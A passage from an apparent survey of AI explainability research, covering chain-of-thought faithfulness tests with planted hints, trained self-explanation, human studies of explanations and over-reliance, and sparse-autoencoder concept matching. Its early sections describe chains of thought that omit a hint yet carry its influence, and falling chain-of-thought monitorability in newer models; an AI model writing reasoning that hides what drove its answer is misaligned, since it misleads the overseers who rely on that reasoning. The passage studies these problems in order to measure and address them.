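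On the three small models, at least 80% of the changed answers came with reasoning that failed the hint test. Replacing the reasoning in those cases with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. The answers that changed depended on the reasoning, even though it never acknowledged the hint.

They also measured how much of the hint's effect passes through the chain of thought. Let p(q, c) be the probability of the hinted answer given question q and chain c. Let q′ be the question with the hint added, and let c′ be the chain the model writes for q′.

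direct effect = p(q′, c) − p(q, c)

indirect effect = p(q, c′) − p(q, c)

For example, suppose the probability is 0.1 without any hint, 0.4 with the hint but the old chain, and 0.5 with the new chain but no hint. The direct effect is then 0.3 and the indirect effect 0.4. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions.

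This is good evidence against the view that the chain has no effect on an answer the model has already settled on. But if a chain transmits the hint's influence without mentioning the hint, its arguments look independent of the professor even though the model might not have written them otherwise. Such a chain would mislead anyone who read it to find out whether the professor influenced the answer.

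Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is weaker. They generated many chains per question and found that, for one model, the chance of at least one acknowledging the professor approached 90% within 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that single chains are incomplete. But a 13% chance per chain would already give 89% over 16 attempts, and users normally read one chain. Also, only 36% of the chains that the automatic judge marked as acknowledging a hint really did, and more attempts make at least one such error more likely. The three-dots result is more reliable, since it held when they kept only chains that contained no words from the hint.

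### Predicting answers to altered questions

Hint experiments test only the cues that an experimenter thought to plant. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposes a more general test, counterfactual simulatability. A person reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a different question. If the explanation doesn't give enough information to do this, the person can decline to predict. A good explanation is general, meaning it allows predictions about new questions, and precise, meaning those predictions are correct.

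The two aims can conflict. If the explanation for the gull photograph (1,1,1) is "because the beak is hooked", a reader would predict "gull" for the three other inputs with a hooked beak. This prediction is right for (1,1,0) but wrong for the two birds on land, so the precision is one third. The explanation "because there is water and the beak is hooked" lets the reader predict only (1,1,0), but that prediction is right.

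A reader may also predict well without the explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor therefore guesses twice, first from the original question and answer and then with the explanation added. If accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, the explanation contributed two percentage points. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same two phases with both people and language models as predictors. Language models make the test cheaper, but they may use clues that a person would miss, so their improvement doesn't guarantee that people would improve too.

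Simulatability measures an explanation's usefulness more directly than its faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava point out that an explanation could let a reader predict a model's answer without mentioning the hint that caused it.

### Training models to describe their own computations

Another approach is to train the model to give accurate descriptions. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this for three kinds of question:

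- What sort of text activates a given direction in a layer?
- How would the output change if an activation were swapped for one from another sentence?
- Would the answer change if a hint were removed, and to what?

Experiments can answer the last two kinds of question. The researchers ran a model on "Paris is the capital of" with an activation taken from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the output changed from France to Italy. To test the effect of a hint, they ran the question again without it. They trained models on some of these results and used the rest to check the descriptions. The first kind of question has no such firm answer, so they compared the descriptions with existing labels for latents and tested how well each description predicted where the direction was active.

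| Description of Qwen3-8B exactly right (%) | Swapped activation | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted in 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers changed.

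Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals, since a trained copy of a model described it better than a different model could. Their results on directions suggest more narrowly that having similar activations matters more than being the same model. Llama-3-8B described directions in its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, about as well as the successor itself did. A judge that compared the descriptions with existing labels gave Llama-3-8B 77.0 and the successor 76.2, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 74.1 at best. Li and colleagues also found that explainers with activations more similar to the target model's gave better descriptions.

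The trained copy describes the original model, not itself, because training changes the copy. It also answers only the kinds of question it was trained on. A user must already suspect a particular hint to ask about it, and anyone who can run the model could then remove the hint and compare the outputs. The method saves effort more clearly for directions, where labels take a lot of work to produce. Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores with 0.8% of the training data. Li and colleagues still want such descriptions confirmed by more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

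Karvonen and colleagues, among others, have scaled up the training of models that answer questions about activations. Goel and colleagues trained a small add-on that describes how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are a related approach.

### Reasoning that models no longer write down

A chain of thought can't explain steps that the model never wrote. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measured how much OpenAI's model can do without written reasoning, and estimates that it completes half of the tasks that take a person about 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had used data up to April 2026 to predict that models could pass seven minutes on this measure by 2028. The new estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of their tasks.

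Chains of thought seem to become harder to monitor as models improve generally. Monitorability is the extent to which an overseer can detect what a model is doing, including misbehaviour. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models which predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing out their reasoning. It predicts that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as a result. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested frontier models before release and found that many of the properties behind monitorability were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-6 Astra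 reports a substantial decrease in monitorability compared with earlier models.

The few tidy lines a language model writes above a correct answer might be all of its reasoning or a small part of it, and a reader can't tell which from the lines alone.

### When written reasoning is informative

Barez and colleagues argue the sceptical position in their 2025 paper, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. According to Zaman and Srivastava's summary, Barez and colleagues accept that chains of thought are useful for communication and monitoring, but call for causal checks before anyone relies on them.

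The case for written reasoning is that it can be part of the model's computation. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers. If a task needs more consecutive steps than the layers can perform, the model has to keep intermediate results somewhere, most obviously in the text. For example, a model that can't multiply two long numbers in a single pass has to write down partial products, and an error in one of them will usually make the answer wrong.

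Hint experiments hardly test this argument. Copying a professor's answer takes no calculation, so the model doesn't need to write about it. A model that rarely acknowledges hints on such questions may still write highly informative reasoning on difficult ones. Young also cites Baker and colleagues for a less demanding standard, which requires the text to correlate with the behaviour that overseers care about but not to mirror the computation.

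*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends monitoring as an imperfect and possibly fragile method to use alongside others. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* scores monitorability by multiplying the share of bad cases a monitor catches by the share of harmless ones it clears, so catching 80% and clearing 90% gives a score of 0.72. It found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. This need not conflict with Anthropic's finding that chains which omit a hint tend to be longer, because OpenAI varied how much reasoning a model did, while Anthropic compared chains that mentioned a hint with chains that didn't.

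The argument from difficulty is convincing but narrower than it first appears. Partial products can show how a model multiplied two numbers, but not whether something in the prompt led it to choose those numbers. The argument also applies only to tasks that the model fails when it can't write, which researchers have to test. After GPT-6 Astra, they need to repeat that test for each new model, because a task that required written reasoning in 2025 may not require it now.

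## Whether explanations help people predict and check a model

A faithful explanation may still be useless to the person who reads it. Researchers have to test whether it helps by giving people a task, such as predicting a model's next output or catching its mistakes. Explanations have helped people with some of these tasks, made no difference on others and sometimes made people perform worse.

### Five kinds of task

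| Task | What participants do | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predict the model's output for a new input | They can anticipate the model | Whether they know the reason for its outputs |
| Spotting wrong outputs | Judge whether an output is correct | They can catch mistakes | Whether the explanation helped or their own knowledge did |
| Finding a planted fault | Look for a flaw that researchers built into the model | The explanation exposes that flaw | Whether it would expose a flaw nobody suspects |
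| Deciding together | Make the final decision after seeing the model's output | Their decisions improve | Whether they understood the model or simply followed it |
| Rating satisfaction | Rate how clear, complete or trustworthy an explanation seems | They like the explanation | Whether they can do anything better with it |

Forward simulation comes closest to measuring understanding. Someone who understands the gull model should predict that it will reject a gull on a lawn. But a high score is little evidence that an explanation helped if participants could have earned it without one. In the earlier collection of 100 photographs, mostly taken at sea, a person who knows nothing about the model and expects "gull" for every hooked beak would predict 95% of the model's decisions, as many as the one-question surrogate tree. Even a perfect explanation could add only five percentage points. If the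 test used only hooked beaks, half at sea and half on land, the same person would score 50%, while someone who had learned that the model also requires water would score 100%.

An explanation can also reveal the output that participants are supposed to predict. A participant who reads "the water and the hooked beak make this a gull" can answer "gull" without understanding the model. Experimenters therefore either leave explanations out of the final test or design them not to reveal the output.

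When people make decisions with a model's help, their average accuracy can be misleading. If a doctor is right 70% of the time and the model 90%, the doctor can reach 90% by always agreeing with it. An explanation that only made the doctor agree more often would therefore look like a success. Cases where the model is wrong are more informative, and experimenters need to report them separately.

### Studies from 2019 to 2022

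Lage and colleagues (2019) tested how the length of a set of rules affects people's ability to use it. Participants used if-then rules to work out which meals or medicines to recommend to imaginary aliens. Longer rules slowed them down, and rules that introduced new concepts slowed them down more, but accuracy changed little. The results show that people can follow fairly long rules if they have time. Because the rules were the whole model, the experiment did not test whether rules extracted from an opaque network would help people predict that network's output.

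Hase and Bansal (2020) ran one of the first careful forward simulation tests. About 30 students predicted a model's outputs, studied examples with explanations, and then predicted outputs again without explanations. The test included equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, so participants could not do well by simply giving the right answer. In a second task, they saw an input with its output and explanation and predicted the output for an altered version. The study used film reviews and a table of personal data to compare LIME, anchors, prototypes, a method that shows how an input would have to change to cross the decision boundary, and a combination of all four. LIME clearly helped with the table, and prototypes helped with the altered inputs. There was no clear evidence that explanations helped in most other cases, and participants' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether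 it helped them.

Nguyen and colleagues (2021) asked 320 laypeople and 11 experts to decide whether to accept an image classifier's label. Heat maps helped them no more than seeing the most similar training images did. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people who saw heat maps did worse than the classifier alone.

Colin and colleagues (2022) used forward simulation with 1,150 participants on three image tasks. Heat maps helped people learn that a classifier told huskies from wolves partly by the background, and also helped with an unfamiliar task involving leaves. They did not help people predict a classifier's mistakes on ordinary photographs from ImageNet. This may be because the mistakes depended on what the classifier detected in a region, while a heat map shows only where the region is.

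Both groups also checked whether faithfulness metrics predicted how well people did. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship and Colin and colleagues found no clear one. On some of Colin and colleagues' datasets, people made worse predictions with explanations that had better scores.

HIVE (2022) used a set of tasks to test heat maps and prototypes as visual explanations, with nearly 1,000 participants. In one task, participants used only the explanation to judge whether a prediction was correct. In another, they compared explanations for four classes and chose the right class. The explanations led people to trust even wrong predictions, and people could not reliably tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the matching part of the new image,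 and their ratings often differed from the network's. The mismatch that Hoffmann and colleagues created with noise and JPEG compression therefore also occurs with unaltered photographs.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained image models on data in which an irrelevant cue, such as a visible tag or a blurred background, correlated with the label. They then tested whether attributions, concept vectors and rankings of training examples could help people find these shortcuts. The methods were ineffective when the person using them did not know which cue to look for, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a blur. Some attributions also seemed to show that models relied on a cue they did not use.

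### Explanations with a known share of error

In the studies by Nguyen and Colin, the methods differed in appearance and complexity as well as in faithfulness, so the results could not isolate the effect of faithfulness. Baer and colleagues varied faithfulness directly. They showed 200 people with university degrees a series of curves, each a random zigzag of 200 points with a peak or valley of 30 points added somewhere. A simulated AI assigned curves with an added peak to Class A and curves with an added valley to Class B. The zigzag had peaks and valleys of its own that were about as large, so the added one was hard to find by eye.

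A heat map over the curve highlighted the part that determined the class. It did not show whether to look for a peak or a valley there, so it did not reveal the class. The researchers made some heat maps less correct by shifting the highlighted region sideways until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the true one. Each participant saw heat maps at one level of correctness. They predicted the class of 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each, and then of 20 more without feedback.

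| Correctness of heat maps | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Could name the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy was clearly lower with heat maps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. Lowering correctness from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, since the researchers could rule out a further drop in accuracy of 0.10, or two extra errors in 20 curves.

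The results left it unclear whether accuracy falls when the correctness of the heat maps drops from 100% to 85%. Measured accuracy fell by 0.066, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.148 to a rise of 0.017. The data are therefore compatible with no loss and with a loss of nearly three curves in 20. Scores with fully correct heat maps also varied more than the researchers had assumed when they chose the sample size. With that much variation, an experiment would need about 125 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.066.

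Baer and colleagues interpret the results as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors no longer matter. A simpler possible reason for the flat part is that accuracy at 70% was already close to guessing and could hardly fall further. The two drops above that level were similar in size, 0.066 and 0.081, which is consistent with understanding declining steadily until none was left.

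With fully correct heat maps, some participants did very well and others stayed near chance, a split that the averages don't show. When the heat maps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 0.75. Errors in the heat maps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to use them.

Of the 51 people with fully correct heat maps, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, which someone guessing would do less than 1% of the time. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule when asked. Nine described a different pattern, and two reported none. These 11 may have learned to use the highlighted region without being able to put the rule into words, which is hard for abstract curves. But an overseer who gave any of those nine descriptions as what the AI relied on would have been wrong, despite predicting the AI well. Across all four groups, another 23 participants described only the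 heat map and not the curve, for example by writing that the AI focused on the hot areas.

Participants rated five statements about the explanations, but the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy, with no average correlation across the groups above 0.24. At 70% and 55% correctness, most people were close to guessing, yet 40% and 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at full correctness. The ratings had a weak to moderate correlation with accuracy (0.28 to 0.43) only when the heat maps were fully correct, and even then mainly among people who were already predicting well. A satisfaction survey is therefore unlikely to show who has misunderstood the model.

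Every group in the experiment received an explanation, so the experiment couldn't test whether a poor heat map is worse than none. The simulated AI was also always right, so a correct explanation described both the AI and the task. A faithful explanation of a model like the gull model has to describe a mistake, and Baer and colleagues propose testing that case next.

### The kinds of explanation people prefer

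Recent studies of explanations in medicine have often measured preferences. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that it is important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. The physicians rated the combination of a box around the relevant region and a written report above the other formats for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. However, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across the formats tested, so the high ratings did not come with an ability to spot errors.

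Preferences also depend on the audience and the situation. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that, in clinical scenarios, both physicians and people standing in for patients valued explanations by causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals than the physicians were. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), participants generally rated what the study calls complete explanations highest. They liked these less for a loan decision, where the most popular explanations included a counterfactual that told applicants what job and income would have secured the loan. Neither finding shows that the preferred explanation helped anyone predict or check the model.

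Interviews suggest one reason why preference and accuracy diverge. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, clinicians commonly wanted explanations that match how they already think about a case. One senior doctor preferred a method because "it fits with my ground truth". Choosing explanations this way carries the same risk as choosing between attributions by intuition.

Concept-based explanations raise the same issue, since their terms are meant to be familiar. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) reports a study in which 116 clinicians diagnosed skin lesions alone, with an AI, and with an AI that explained itself through the features dermatologists use. The explanations increased clinicians' trust and confidence but did not make diagnoses significantly more accurate than the AI's predictions alone. Trust rose more when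 the AI's explanation was closer to the clinician's own. That is reasonable if the clinician is right, but it would also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing when the AI and the clinician share a mistake.

Other evaluations ask people to judge the concepts themselves. *FaCT* (2025), a method that traces an image network's outputs through concepts, showed people the ten images that most strongly activated each concept and asked how interpretable it was. Participants found its concepts easier to interpret than those of a baseline. The survey had 38 complete responses divided among ten groups with different questions, so fewer than four people on average judged each item. It measured whether people could see a common theme in the images. Unlike the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, it did not test whether concepts helped people predict the network's output.

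### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Suppose the gull model classifies a cormorant on the water as a gull and a user sees the explanation "hooked beak". The user may agree because the bird does have a hooked beak. An explanation that listed the water first would be more likely to raise doubts. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) uses the term cognitive deference for giving an AI's recommendation more weight than one's own assessment, and notes that this can be appropriate if the recommendation is good. The harm comes from deferring equally to good and bad recommendations.

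Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured both. They asked 623 laypeople to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs, with help from an AI in either the first or second round. The AI classified ten of the 12 correctly. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the predicted label, or a written explanation. The table gives the change in participants' accuracy in percentage points.

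| Shown to participants | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Formats that raised people's accuracy more when the AI was right also lowered it more when the AI was wrong. Written explanations had the best average only because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with showing the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, written explanations would lower average accuracy with any AI that was right less than about 58% of the time. Across all formats, people with AI help were right 75.8% of the time, below the AI's own 83.3%.

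The written explanations were plausible rather than faithful, because a separate model, GPT-4V, wrote reasons for whatever the classifier had predicted. When the classifier mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, for example, the text matched the mole's features to the standard signs of melanoma, such as asymmetry. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

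Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming a skin disease without a list of options. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without help, and the AI's suggestions raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Adding written explanations to the prediction did not significantly improve accuracy further, but it did bring physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, as DHInsights reports. Wrong suggestions did not mislead the physicians the way they misled laypeople. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, which is plausible, but the task may also have contributed, because physicians who averaged 11.5% without help had little accuracy to lose. Xu and colleagues warn against comparing the two experiments directly. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

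Expertise did not protect clinicians from a biased AI in another experiment. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a deliberately biased AI with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The explanations did not cause the fall. In the original study, by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), the same AI without explanations lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, which was not significantly different from the fall with explanations.

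Incorrect explanations can make people perform worse. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which deliberately incorrect explanations made people, particularly non-experts, worse at identifying birds. In another experiment, by Spitzer and colleagues, incorrect explanations of architectural styles also impaired participants' performance after they had stopped using the AI.

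### When explanations reduce over-reliance

People are more likely to check a model when checking takes less effort than doing the task themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) showed this with mazes in which an AI suggested an exit and the explanation marked a route to it. In a hard maze, checking whether the marked route crossed a wall was much quicker than solving the maze, and explanations reduced over-reliance. The explanation made little difference in an easy maze because people could check the answer without help. A heat map on a skin lesion doesn't make checking easier for a layperson, who can look at the marked region and still not be able to tell whether the diagnosis is right.

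*Beyond Explainable AI* argues that verifying outputs is a more reliable basis for trust than explaining them. In the maze experiment, the explanations that helped were the ones that made verification easier, which suggests that explanation and verification overlap. A sufficient reason or a short calculation might do the same for someone able to check it.

The timing of the AI's suggestion also matters. Xu and colleagues had some participants decide before they saw the suggestion and others after. When the suggestion was wrong, both laypeople and physicians did worse if they had seen it first. Deciding first gives people their own answer to compare with the AI's.

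*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites evidence that contrastive information, which draws attention to inconsistencies between an explanation and the output, can help people reason more critically. It also describes earlier attempts to reduce over-reliance by communicating uncertainty with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". Such phrases can help only if the model is less certain when it is more likely to be wrong.

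Explanations of wrong outputs can even lead people to the right answer. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, laypeople interpreted radiology reports. In some tasks, their first judgement and the AI's prediction were both wrong, but they switched to the correct answer after seeing the AI's explanation. The study suggests that the explanation made them reflect on their own decision. If so, an explanation can be useful whether or not it is convincing, because it gives people reasoning they can question.

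### What the null results count against

When an experiment finds that an explanation doesn't help, the explanation may be useless, or the task may be unable to detect its benefit. Baer and colleagues make a good case for the second possibility in many image studies. People can often classify a photograph just by looking at it, and Nguyen and colleagues' participants frequently succeeded even when the heat map highlighted the wrong place. The explanation methods in such studies also tend to differ only slightly on faithfulness metrics, which are unreliable. These studies could therefore easily miss a real connection between faithfulness and understanding. Small studies can also miss real effects, so Baer and colleagues tested whether they could rule out a meaningful difference instead of relying on the lack of a statistically significant one.

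These objections apply more strongly to some disappointing results than to others. Finding an unsuspected shortcut is one of the main purposes of explaining a model, so failure on that task is hard to dismiss as artificial. People also don't always ignore the explanations that fail to help them. In Xu and colleagues' study, laypeople paid attention to the written explanations and made more mistakes because they followed them.

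Baer and colleagues' experiment excluded visual intuition and controlled how faithful the explanations were, so its results are the hardest to attribute to either. Even with perfect heat maps, more than half of the participants predicted fewer than 16 of the 20 curves correctly. The short training and the noisy curves may account for some of this. But a heat map also leaves the reader to work out what matters inside the highlighted region, as it did with the gull's beak. An experiment could measure how much of the failure comes from that missing information by giving one group the heat map and another group the heat map plus the rule "a peak means Class A".

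## How closely machine concepts match human ones

To work out what matters inside a highlighted region, readers usually try concepts they already have, which works only if the model uses similar ones. Researchers test whether it does by comparing explanations with human annotations and by checking whether networks and people group the same things together.

### Overlap with human annotations

The simplest comparison is the pointing game. A heat map counts as a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside a region that people outlined, and the result is the share of hits over many images. A stricter measure divides the overlap between the highlighted and outlined regions by the total area they cover. Network Dissection applies this measure to single units.

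For text, experimenters compare the highlighted words with the words that annotators marked as reasons for their own judgement. Precision P is the share of highlighted words that the annotators also marked, and recall R is the share of marked words that the explanation highlights. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If an explanation highlights three words of a film review and the annotators marked two, with one word in common, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4.

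All these measures of plausibility can give an unfaithful explanation a high score. Suppose the gull photograph (1,1,1) has 400 pixels of beak, 3,600 of back and 40,000 of water, and a birdwatcher outlines the beak and the back.

| Highlighted region | Overlap with the birdwatcher's outline |
|---|---|
| Beak and back | 1 |
| Beak only | 0.1 |
| Water and beak | 0.009 |

The water and the beak together guarantee the decision "gull", so the map that shows both is the most accurate, but it gets the lowest score. The two maps that would please the birdwatcher leave out the background.

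The pointing game checks only the highest pixel in a heat map, so its score can miss the water even when the map includes it. If a map spreads each region's Shapley value evenly over its pixels, the water's 0.5 comes to 0.0000125 per pixel and the beak's 0.4 comes to 0.001. The highest pixel is then on the beak, so the map scores a hit although half of the total lies on the water.

Low overlap can mean that the explanation is unfaithful or that the model relies on something people would not. If an attribution does well on faithfulness tests, low overlap is a useful warning of a shortcut. But overlap compares only locations, not what the network detected there.

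### Matching latents to annotated attributes

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares latents with named attributes instead of locations. It uses the 312 attributes of the CUB bird photographs and the 80 object labels of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. A latent counts as "on" for an image if its activation is above zero. The F1 score measures how well the images where the latent is on match the images that have the attribute.

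Allowing several latents per attribute makes up for splitting, where one attribute is divided among several latents. Suppose the first three of six photographs show a hooked beak, so the annotation is (1,1,1,0,0,0). A latent that is on for the first two, (1,1,0,0,0,0), has a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.8. Another latent, (0,0,1,0,0,0), is on for only the third. If the concept counts as detected whenever either latent is on, F1 rises to 1.

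A program builds the group one latent at a time. It compares every latent with the part of the annotation that the group does not yet cover, adds the best one, and stops when F1 no longer rises or the group has three members. Adding latents cannot undo a false alarm, so the first choice matters. For example, a latent with the pattern (1,1,1,1,0,0) has an F1 of 0.86, higher than the 0.8 above, but it is also on for a photograph without a hooked beak. If the program starts with it, F1 cannot rise above 0.86. Klotz and colleagues recommend choosing latents by F0.5, a variant that gives precision more weight. Under F0.5, this latent scores 0.79 and (1,1,0,0,0,0) scores 0.91, so the program starts with the second and finds the perfect pair.

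Joining latents with "or" works when the autoencoder has split a concept into cases, such as gulls in flight and gulls on water. It does not suit the researchers' own example, a striped belly represented by one latent for stripes and one for bellies, because the joined latents would also activate for striped wings and plain bellies.

### Editing one attribute

A latent can match an attribute just because it responds to something else that usually appears with that attribute. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one, or to remove one kind of object from a scene. After checking the results, they kept 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes.

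When a solid breast becomes spotted, the latents matched to "spotted" should turn on and those matched to "solid" should turn off. The response score is

Δ_add − Δ_rem

where each Δ is the average change in whether the matched group is on. If the "spotted" group turns on in six of ten pairs and the "solid" group turns off in three, the score is 0.6 − (−0.3) = 0.9. The maximum is 2 for the birds and 1 for the scenes, where the edits only removed objects.

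Klotz and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs with 128 to 4,096 latents, trained on activations from CLIP and DINOv2. Larger dictionaries match more attributes by chance, and even untrained autoencoders matched better with more latents. The researchers subtracted the untrained score to correct for this, but a better match still did not guarantee a better response. On the birds with CLIP, the TopK design's match improved up to 2,048 latents, while its response score peaked early and then fell sharply. On the scenes, three of the four designs responded less well at the largest sizes, although their matches stayed about the same or improved. The decline was milder with DINOv2. The researchers recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

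On the birds, all four designs matched the attributes much less closely than a linear probe trained on the labels. The probe has the advantage of labels, but its success shows that the activations contain attribute information that the latents do not isolate.

Klotz and colleagues also checked whether three older metrics could tell trained autoencoders from untrained ones:

- The MonoSemanticity score measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another. It hardly changed on either collection.
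- The Feature Monosemanticity Score uses a predictor that relates latents to attributes. It failed on the birds but not on the scenes.
- CKNNA measures whether images with similar activations also have similar latents. It was higher for the untrained autoencoder.

The first two measures were designed for single latents, but the researchers averaged them over whole dictionaries, so the measures' failure is partly due to how they were used. For untrained autoencoders, the researchers' own match score was clearly lower and the response score was almost zero.

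The response score does not measure whether other latents changed too. When the researchers checked groups matched to attributes that an edit should have left alone, 21% switched on or off for the birds and 12% for the scenes. They describe these rates as low, but 21% is high for anyone who wants to read a single latent as a concept. The image generator may have caused some of these changes, since about a tenth of the bird pairs that passed the automatic check were probably still faulty.

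The labels limit the method as well. For "orange upperparts", three of the four images with the strongest response showed birds with orange underparts, so the latents captured the colour but not its location. For "striped breast", one of the top four images was labelled wrongly even though the pattern was visible. As in Network Dissection, a latent for something nobody labelled is unlikely to be matched.

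### When a model's concept conflicts with the list

A concept missing from a human list can change how the listed concepts relate to each other. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But a traveller who descends towards the centre of the Earth gets closer to both poles, which the person can't make sense of without adding depth as a concept.

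To look for such cases, the researchers take two listed concepts from a concept bottleneck model and one latent from a sparse autoencoder trained on the same activations. If both concepts are similar to the latent, or both are opposed to it, one would expect them to be similar to each other. If only one is opposed to it, one would expect them to be opposed to each other. The three are frustrated when this expectation fails:

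sign(s₁₂) ≠ sign(s₁ⱼ × s₂ⱼ)

A latent clashes with a pair of listed concepts when the product of its similarities to them has the opposite sign to their similarity to each other. The pair's frustration is the size of the largest such product over all latents. For example, suppose two distances have a similarity of −0.4 to each other, on a scale from −1 to 1, and similarities of −0.6 and −0.5 to the latent, depth. The product of the last two is 0.3, which has the opposite sign to −0.4, so the pair's frustration is 0.3 if no other latent gives a larger clashing product.

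Three quantities can all be negatively correlated with one another without inconsistency, so Parisini and colleagues overstate the problem when they call this a contradiction. It shows only that the quantities do not divide into two opposing groups.

Ordinary similarity between directions did not reveal frustration in their tests. They therefore weight directions by how much they matter to the task, using a separate classifier trained on the same activations:

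F = average of p(1 − p) g gᵀ

similarity of u and v = uᵀFv / √(uᵀFu × vᵀFv)

Here p is the classifier's predicted probability and g is the gradient of its score with respect to the activations. The average covers examples near the decision boundary, where p is between 0.2 and 0.8. The measure depends heavily on this classifier. If the classifier were linear, g would be the same for every example, so every similarity would be 1 or −1 and no three directions could be frustrated.

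In simulations, the researchers controlled how hidden concepts were related to the listed ones. Bottleneck models were 78.3% accurate when the two were independent, 71.8% when they were related without conflict, and 69.9% when they conflicted. Accuracy therefore fell by 6.5 percentage points when the concepts were related, and by only another 1.9 when they also conflicted.

They then trained bottleneck models with and without a third concept on two real tasks. For gulls and terns, the listed concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the third was a solid wing pattern. For sarcastic headlines, the listed concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the third was the intensity of the sentiment.

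| Task | Frustration without third concept | With it | Accuracy without | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull or tern | 0.068 | 0.006 | 63.9% | 75.5% |
| Sarcastic or not | 0.045 | 0.005 | 72.8% | 80.5% |

The evidence is weak. Both drops in frustration were only just statistically significant (p = 0.0488), across ten training runs that shared most of their data, and neither gain in accuracy was significant. The researchers also chose each third concept because its correlations with the other two clashed. The results suggest that frustration falls when someone adds a missing concept they already know about, but they do not show that the measure can help anyone find an unknown one.

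### Choosing the odd one out

An odd-one-out test can compare networks with people without a list of concepts. A person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the others. A program then computes how similar the network's activations are for each pair of pictures, and the picture outside the most similar pair is the network's odd one out. Suppose the similarity is 0.8 for a lizard and a fern, 0.5 for the lizard and a dog, and 0.2 for the fern and the dog. The network's odd one out is the dog, while most people would pick the fern. The score is the share of picture sets on which the network's odd one out matches the person's, and random guessing gives 33%.

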